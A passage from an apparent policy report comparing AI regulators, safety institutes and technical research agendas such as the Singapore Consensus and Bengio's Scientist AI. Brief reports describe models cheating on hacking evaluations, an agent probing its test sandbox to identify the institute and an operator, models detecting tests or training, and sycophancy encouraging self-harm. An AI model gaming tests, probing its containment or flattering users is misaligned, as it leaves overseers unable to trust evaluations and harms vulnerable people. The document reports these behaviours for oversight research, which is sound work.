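The institute published its unflattering finding about Astra, and OpenAI still gave it the next model before release. This is some evidence that a tester can rely on companies' goodwill and still publish results that embarrass them, but it covers only one company and one finding, and nobody outside can see results that the institute chose not to publish. Voluntary access also has some advantages. Companies may show a research partner more than they would show an official who could use it against them, and a law that gave AISI the power to punish could make them more guarded.

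### The American centre and the Super Intelligence Force

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate companies. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million to establish CAISI's predecessor, far less than the £100 million Britain began with.

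CAISI can nevertheless work quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its assessment 22 days later. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its general ability was similar to that of an American model from about six months earlier, and its hacking ability to that of one from about four months earlier. AISI ran its own tests and measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model. This agreement between separate teams is good evidence that both know how to measure hacking ability.

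Neither institute needed permission for these tests, because anyone can download an open-weight model. Government testers are therefore guaranteed access only to models that can no longer be recalled. They depend on the developer's voluntary cooperation to test a model before release, when it could still be stopped.

American officials have used their authority over releases, but not through CAISI. The request about British testing came from a White House office. Earlier in 2026 the government also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites. These decisions were swift, as Bengio and colleagues wanted, but they did not come from a regulator that had published its criteria in advance.

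On 4 October President Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Five days later the task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, though The Straits Times mentioned no law or penalty behind the demand. The scientists who wrote about containment asked for compulsory reports later that month. They also wanted the record of failures to be made public eventually, which would be an unusual step for an intelligence chief.

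### The European AI Office and the Chinese regulator

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest formal powers over general-purpose models of any Western body. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission, acting through the office, demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, with help from independent experts if necessary. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53.

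These powers suit models on the market better than models not yet released. A developer must notify the Commission when a model reaches the computing threshold for "systemic risk", which can happen before release, but the Act does not require the Commission's approval for release. The office had over 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists, and it had many duties besides testing frontier models.

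These enforcement powers were less than ten weeks old when the EU's technology chief told Reuters in October that the Act was sufficient. That was too soon for there to be an enforcement record that could support the claim. The office might get much of what it wants just by asking, since companies know it can fine them. But a threat to recall a model is credible only if the office can defend its technical reasons in court against a company that knows the model far better.

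China has been able to keep some chatbots off the market for longer. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The regulator's rules are largely about what a chatbot tells people, especially on politics, so a model could pass and still be good at hacking.

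| Body | Access before release | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Voluntary | None |
| US CAISI | Voluntary | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | Notice of the largest models; no approval needed for release | Documents, evaluations, recalls and fines |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Compulsory assessment for many public services | Can refuse registration |

### Hassabis's standards body

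In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the US government help launch a standards body to develop benchmarks for AI risks and use them to evaluate new language models before their broad release, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

This would have one organisation design and run tests, as AISI already does, but for American companies at home. The organisation could probably pay better than a government department and replace an obsolete benchmark without a vote in Congress. Its authority would depend on what happens after a model fails. If it could only publish the score, it would be an American version of AISI. If Congress made passing compulsory, it would in effect be a licensing authority, and the companies' influence over it would become a serious concern.

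American finance has a precedent for the second version. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority is a private organisation funded by the stockbroking firms it oversees. Most firms have to belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A similar arrangement for AI would reduce the number of experts the government has to hire, much as safety cases do, but it would still need public officials with enough expertise to notice when the standards body was too lenient.

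Tests before broad release would also miss models that companies use only internally, such as the unreleased one that helped attack Hugging Face. A standards body could cover these models only if companies also had to submit them before internal use.

The intelligence chief who leads the Super Intelligence Force can see secret information and reach the president quickly, but outsiders will find it hard to check the decisions. Hassabis's standards body can publish its methods and consult researchers, but it would have to learn about classified threats from the government.

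### Lessons from drug, nuclear and aviation regulators

Older regulators have faced most of the practical problems that these bodies face. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, already reviews medical devices that contain AI, and had authorised over 1,250 of them by early 2025. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, judges the FDA's accountability by three conditions: an overseer must be able to see what a company does, make the company justify it before a competent body, and impose consequences. The FDA reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, and can recall a product or withdraw its authorisation. By the same conditions, AISI sees what companies choose to show it, and it can question them but cannot impose consequences.

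Pay is the most obvious obstacle. AISI advertised senior research posts at up to about £145,000 in 2025, while American AI companies offered roughly two to three times as much for similar work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri observe that the institute has still recruited well, helped by special recruitment arrangements. People will accept less money for interesting work and early access to the best models, so the institute could also lose staff if there is another dispute over access. The FDA had similar difficulties, and in 2016 Congress let it pay hard-to-find scientists up to the president's salary of $400,000.

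Fees are another solution. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA to review their applications, and in return the agency has committed to deadlines, now about ten months for a standard application and six for an urgent one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. A fee large enough to support a hundred well-paid testers would be a minor expense for frontier developers that spend billions of dollars on computing. But a regulator may become reluctant to upset the companies that fund it, so the law has to set the fees rather than leave them to negotiation.

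Staff who move between government and industry bring both knowledge and conflicts of interest. AISI could not have begun so quickly without people from DeepMind. Legislators worry more about officials who leave for industry. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the government to express concern that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had accepted a global lobbying role. American aviation law bars former Federal Aviation Administration safety inspectors from representing an airline before the agency for two years after they leave. The American nuclear regulator, which stations inspectors at power plants, moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the operator. Both rules would suit evaluators embedded at AI companies. A much longer ban on industry jobs would probably deter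 the specialists whom governments most need.

Secrecy creates a different staffing problem. Officials who assess whether a model can help to build weapons or attack critical infrastructure may need classified information. In 2025 a top-secret American clearance typically took around eight months. Normally only citizens can get one, and many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. AISI's work on Zero Energy suggests a partial answer, because only some of the people involved in such a project need to see classified information. The institute and a private firm built the range, and the NCSC, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, reviewed the design. The institute published a technical report.

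Slow purchasing can also ruin a test programme. A government contract that took six months to award could easily span the release of both Astra models. The tests themselves cost little to run, at about $2,000 for 12 runs of $168 each. AISI saves some time by writing its own testing software and publishing it for others to use. A regulator could also keep standing contracts with several security firms, to avoid starting a new purchase each time a model defeated its latest range.

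The FDA's deadlines are a less helpful guide for regulating AI. Ten months is a reasonable time to examine a drug that will stay on the market for decades, but a frontier model may have two successors by then. An AI regulator would need something like continuous inspection, with evaluators who already know the developer's systems when a new model arrives.

Rost is cautious about generalising from the FDA's success. Most of the AI devices the agency has authorised are narrow systems that its reviewers can understand, and 76% are for radiology. By early 2025 it had authorised no device based on generative AI. Frontier AI has both weaker institutions and more capable systems, so a comparison of six cases cannot show which makes oversight harder. If weak institutions are the cause, legislatures can fix much of the problem by giving regulators more money and powers.

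The AI Security Institute's own results suggest that AI systems themselves also make testing less reliable. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. According to the institute, an AI agent inside one of its isolated test environments had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity in April, despite initial countermeasures. Neither higher salaries nor the power to recall a model would have prevented this. A regulator that can't trust its own tests needs better methods, which so far have to come from technical research.

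## The technical research agenda compared with the regulatory calls

AI researchers have also jointly written texts about the methods that regulators lack. Like the letter of January 2015, these texts call for research rather than legislation. The leading example, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, lists technical problems that scientists from rival companies and countries agree are worth solving.

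### How the Singapore Consensus came about

The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting that the Singapore government held on 26 April 2025. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a notice from Singapore's AI safety institute, calls the text "a living document". According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, over 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to it. A second meeting in May 2026 drew more than 100 people from 13 countries, and the second edition followed in July. Its contributors work at universities, non-profits, government testing institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

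The writers began with proposals from the International AI Safety Report, an evidence survey that Bengio chairs and 29 governments back. A 14-member steering committee and the conference participants then commented on several rounds of drafts. This process makes it easier to add a topic than to drop one. The contributors also concede that they disagree about which topics matter most, so the agenda would give little help to a funder who could afford only three projects.

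Competitors could work together on the text because much of it covers "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that companies can share with little harm to themselves. Boeing and Airbus share safety information for the same reason. An AI company loses almost nothing by giving a rival its filter for removing weapons instructions from training data.

### The four areas of research

The first area is risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. Testers can report only the worst behaviour they managed to provoke, so a model may be capable of worse. Even tests with the safeguards removed cannot put a reliable upper limit on the harm. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed that GPT-4o was so flattering that it encouraged unhealthy behaviour in some people, including self-harm.

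Development covers building safer systems. One unsolved problem is how to protect an open-weight model from people who download it and train its safeguards away. Methods that make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have typically failed after a few hundred steps of further training. Leaving the knowledge out from the start works better. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering texts about biological hazards out of a model's training data made it over ten times more resistant to learning the material later than safeguards added after training. Nobody knows which other abilities this works for. It would probably work poorly for hacking, because a model that can write and repair software has already learned much of what it needs to find flaws.

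Control means monitoring a system in use and stepping in when it misbehaves. Developers increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, including during safety tests, but nobody has verified that the supervising systems are trustworthy. A company that delegates supervision this way may also stop understanding how its safeguards work.

The last area is societal resilience, or limiting the damage when prevention fails. If an AI agent harms a website, for instance, the site's owner needs to find out who runs the agent. Engineers are developing digital credentials for this purpose, but the credentials will help only if most companies adopt them. Many websites already publish a file listing the pages that automated visitors should avoid, but some popular agents ignore it.

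Resilience became a separate area only in the 2026 edition, because a year of growing misuse and malfunctions had exposed gaps in prevention. This brings the agenda closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The second edition also treats models that recognize tests or cheat on them as a practical obstacle that testers now face, and it has a companion report on managing AI agents. That report gives ten principles, such as "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

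### How "Scientist AI" is meant to work

Most of this agenda is about making existing kinds of model safer. Bengio has proposed a different kind, called Scientist AI, which would make predictions without having goals of its own. The consensus mentions it as a possible guardrail for AI agents.

Current models learn from text written by people and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the models for answers that people approve of, which teaches the models to influence people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that would remove both effects.

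The first step is to label the training data. If a company has written that its product is safe, the label shows that the company made this claim on a certain date and leaves open whether the product is safe. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts.

A model called the Predictor then learns to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, given everything in the data. Its developers train it only to explain a fixed set of data, and never reward or penalise it for what happens after someone acts on its answers. Training would therefore not reward a Predictor for making its own forecasts come true. To stop it from merely repeating what people say, the design makes it consider "X is true" as one possible explanation whenever somebody has claimed X. If many unconnected sources report X, its truth usually explains the reports better than many separate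 mistakes would.

An ordinary program receives a goal from a person and proposes actions. The Predictor estimates the harm each action might do, but does not act itself. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the program compares these estimates with limits that people have set.

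The guardrail in the formal version compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. Suppose a patch for a security flaw has a 2% chance of shutting down a hospital's computers. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw and would have a 5% chance of shutting them down without the patch, installing it lowers the risk and the guardrail allows it. If the chance without the patch is only 0.1%, installing it makes a shutdown about twenty times as likely, and a strict guardrail would block it.

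### The safety argument and its limits

Bengio and colleagues also offer a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Its central result is

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all possible Predictors that fit the data equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. As a hypothetical example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

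They expect R to be tiny because a serious harmful plan would need the Predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. If a plan had to pass 12 checks, and a faulty Predictor independently missed the danger at each one a tenth of the time, it would miss the danger at all 12 once in a trillion times. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful results.

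The inequality is simple, so the safety case depends on whether R and C are small, which nobody can measure because the complete system does not yet exist. Errors can also share a cause. For example, a Predictor with little data about a new type of software flaw might approve every action that exploits it. The proof does not cover honest mistakes of this kind or deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor, and it does not show that an agent built around the Predictor would be safe.

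Labelling is another large gap, because Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it. A company's press release is easy to label as a claim, but it will be much harder to label most of the internet without errors that distort what the Predictor learns about the world.

### What LawZero has built

LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that Bengio founded in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, is developing Scientist AI. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that monitors other companies' AI systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia would provide computing power to train and evaluate core components at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had promised up to C$300 million in support.

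By late 2026 the project had therefore produced a detailed theory but no working Scientist AI that outsiders could test. LawZero has published experiments on existing open models. In one, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence and then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Models could also learn from examples to distinguish two types of disturbance, one of which developers have used in training, so a model might be able to notice that it is being trained. This is a reason to look for designs with no goals to protect, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI works.

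### One hazard, two routes

It is already common for a developer to find that its new model can detect serious flaws in widely used software. According to the 2026 consensus, new models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software more than tenfold. Defenders and attackers both want this ability, so removing it would also deprive defenders of it.

In the technical agenda, testers build harder tests to measure how well a model can find security flaws. Engineers limit what the model can connect to and add a monitor that tries to distinguish a hospital checking its own network from a criminal probing it. Others work on getting fixes to users before attackers find the same flaws.

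Under the regulatory approach, the model crosses a capability threshold, which triggers the same duties as in the hospital example. The developer submits a safety case, and the regulator can delay the release or limit it to vetted defenders.

| | Technical research | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Researchers and funders, then each developer that adopts the result | A legislature and a regulator, and several governments if developers are in different countries |
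| What counts as success | A safeguard that stops attacks and still lets defenders work | Every developer covered by the rule uses an adequate safeguard |
| How soon results can come | Work can start at once, but a solution may never come | An emergency order can take days, a law often takes years |
| If one developer refuses | Nobody can make it adopt the safeguard | The regulator can fine or stop it, if it has jurisdiction |
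| How failure would show | Someone defeats the safeguard, ideally in a test | Developers break the rule, or obey it and the harm continues |

Research has less of a speed advantage over regulation than the table might suggest. In California, almost two years passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the date SB 53 took effect, and LawZero expects to need at least a year and a half from its founding to its first demonstration. Developers would then still have to adopt the product. But an international agreement can take far longer than a state law or a demonstration, as the talks on autonomous weapons show.

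The case for a binding rule is much stronger for misuse than for accidents. If four out of five developers isolate their test systems properly, they prevent their own accidents whatever the fifth does. But if four block requests for help with hacking and the fifth doesn't, criminals can use the fifth company's model, and better safeguards at the other four would do little to protect the public.

Failure can be hard to see in both technical safeguards and regulation. A monitor that misses only attacks nobody has thought of will pass every test until somebody uses one of them. A law can look successful because all the companies file their reports on time, even if the reports leave out the most important incidents. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53. People would notice both kinds of failure sooner if independent experts looked for them.

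### What rules and research need from each other

Every regulatory step depends on technical research. A capability threshold requires a test that can measure the capability, a safety case requires evidence that the safeguards work, and a vetted-access rule requires a reliable way to identify users and spot misuse. Without these, a regulator can still demand documents or forbid a release, but it cannot tell which releases are safe.

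Someone also has to require that research results be used. The 2026 consensus acknowledges this, although it leaves policy research out of its scope. It says that researchers had known for years how to mitigate some prominent incidents of the past year, and that market incentives had not been enough to prevent them.

Sexual deepfakes are a clear example. Most closed models from reputable developers refuse to make them, and the consensus describes the science of preventing them as comparatively mature. Yet some commercial providers lacked effective safeguards, and UNICEF estimated that images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries were turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. More research would help with open models, whose safeguards people can remove. But providers that leave known safeguards off their own services need a reason to install them, which a law can provide.

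Rules can also supply researchers with data. Lu and Bengio point out that no single organisation or country sees enough failures and near misses to identify every new risk. They want governments to agree on common formats for safety evidence, so that trusted organisations can combine records from many countries without exposing companies' secrets. For a model that finds software flaws, researchers might learn from these records which warning signs usually come before a serious attack.

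Both kinds of text reflect this dependence. The 2024 *Science* paper asks for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, and the 2026 consensus asks policymakers to set up reporting systems that give researchers evidence.

### Technical AI governance and the counting of computing power

Researchers in technical AI governance build tools for making and enforcing rules on AI. They ask, for example, how an inspector could check what a company is doing with its computers without learning the company's secrets.

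For training, this is partly arithmetic. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips are busy 40% of the time, the run uses about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's threshold of 10²⁶. An inspector who knew the number of chips and how long they ran could check whether the company had declared the run correctly.

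The chips could supply this information. Each chip might hold a secret key that its owner could not read, and use it to sign a record of how much work it had done. The inspector could check the signature without seeing the model or the data. The consensus lists such mechanisms as a research priority, and the scientists who met in Venice in 2024 also proposed them. Engineers still have to make them efficient and hard to tamper with.

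As Osogami objected, a count of training computation leaves out inference, the computing a model does while it works. The EU's AI Act and the US executive order that President Trump has since revoked both set thresholds for training and did not address inference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations of training may need only 10²⁴, well below both thresholds, if the model tries many answers or reasons at greater length.

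It is also harder to check what people use inference for. Answering millions of short questions in a data centre could take as much computing as running a few hundred agents that search for software flaws. To tell these uses apart, the provider would have to look at what its customers are doing, which intrudes on their privacy much more than counting chips does.

Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference, and found that 15 rest on technology that major companies already use. That rating covers only the underlying technology, not a finished tool for regulators. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Such a state could falsify records or run a different model from the one it declared. The ratings also involve judgement. A second assessor checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

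These tools could therefore help a government supervise cooperative companies at home fairly soon. A treaty between the United States and China would need much better tools, because each side would have to assume that the other might cheat.

### Whether technical work should come first

Some people would rather solve the technical problems before writing rules, and the training thresholds give them a good argument. Legislators chose thresholds they could measure, but developers then found another way to make models more capable, and the thresholds are still in the law. A rule that named a particular hacking test would become outdated even faster. Companies would then spend money on passing a test that no longer measured the danger, and people would believe they were safer than they were.

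They can also argue that a law cannot create a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. If a government required every agent to have a guardrail like Scientist AI today, no company could comply. Be Giant argues similarly that regulation alone cannot bring AI under control because "a technical problem needs a technical foundation". LeCun's view that the summer's break-ins were engineering failures might also lead people to favour better engineering over new law.

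One answer is that many useful rules require no new research. Companies already know how to report an incident, protect a model from theft, disconnect a test network and give an auditor access. If they do not do these things voluntarily, more research will not change that. A law that relies on safety cases and an expert agency also does not have to name a particular test.

Governments have also successfully demanded technology that was not ready. In 1970 the US Congress required carmakers to cut the main pollutants in car exhaust by about 90% by the middle of the decade, before they had a practical way to do it. Carmakers missed the original deadlines, but the prospect of a binding limit gave companies a strong reason to develop catalytic converters, and most new American cars had them by the 1975 model year.

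But this worked partly because inspectors could measure exhaust emissions. Nobody can yet measure the probability that an AI system will escape human control, so a legal limit on it would be nearly impossible to enforce. The argument for putting technical work first is therefore strongest for the most dangerous future systems, and weak for ordinary precautions that companies could take now. Governments can still refuse to permit these future systems until researchers find a way to demonstrate safety, as Cohen and his co-authors propose for long-term planning agents.

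### The people behind both kinds of text

Many of the people who want more technical research also want regulation. Seven of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee co-authored the *Science* paper calling for regulators with the power to license and halt AI systems: Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Dawn Song, Xue Lan and Tegan Maharaj. Sören Mindermann, one of the three lead writers of the consensus, was also a co-author. Tegmark, another committee member, helped organise the open letters of 2015. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, also contributed to the consensus.

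This overlap partly reflects who organises such meetings and whom they invite, so it is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The committee also included the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Still, the overlap shows that some of the best-informed supporters of regulation do not expect it to replace engineering.

Cohen has worked on technical research and regulation at the same time. He proposed a ban on long-term planning agents and co-wrote the safety argument for the Predictor, which might one day do some of those agents' work more safely. Bengio has also worked on both. On the day Canada and Germany announced their support for LawZero, he said that the world also needed guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026).
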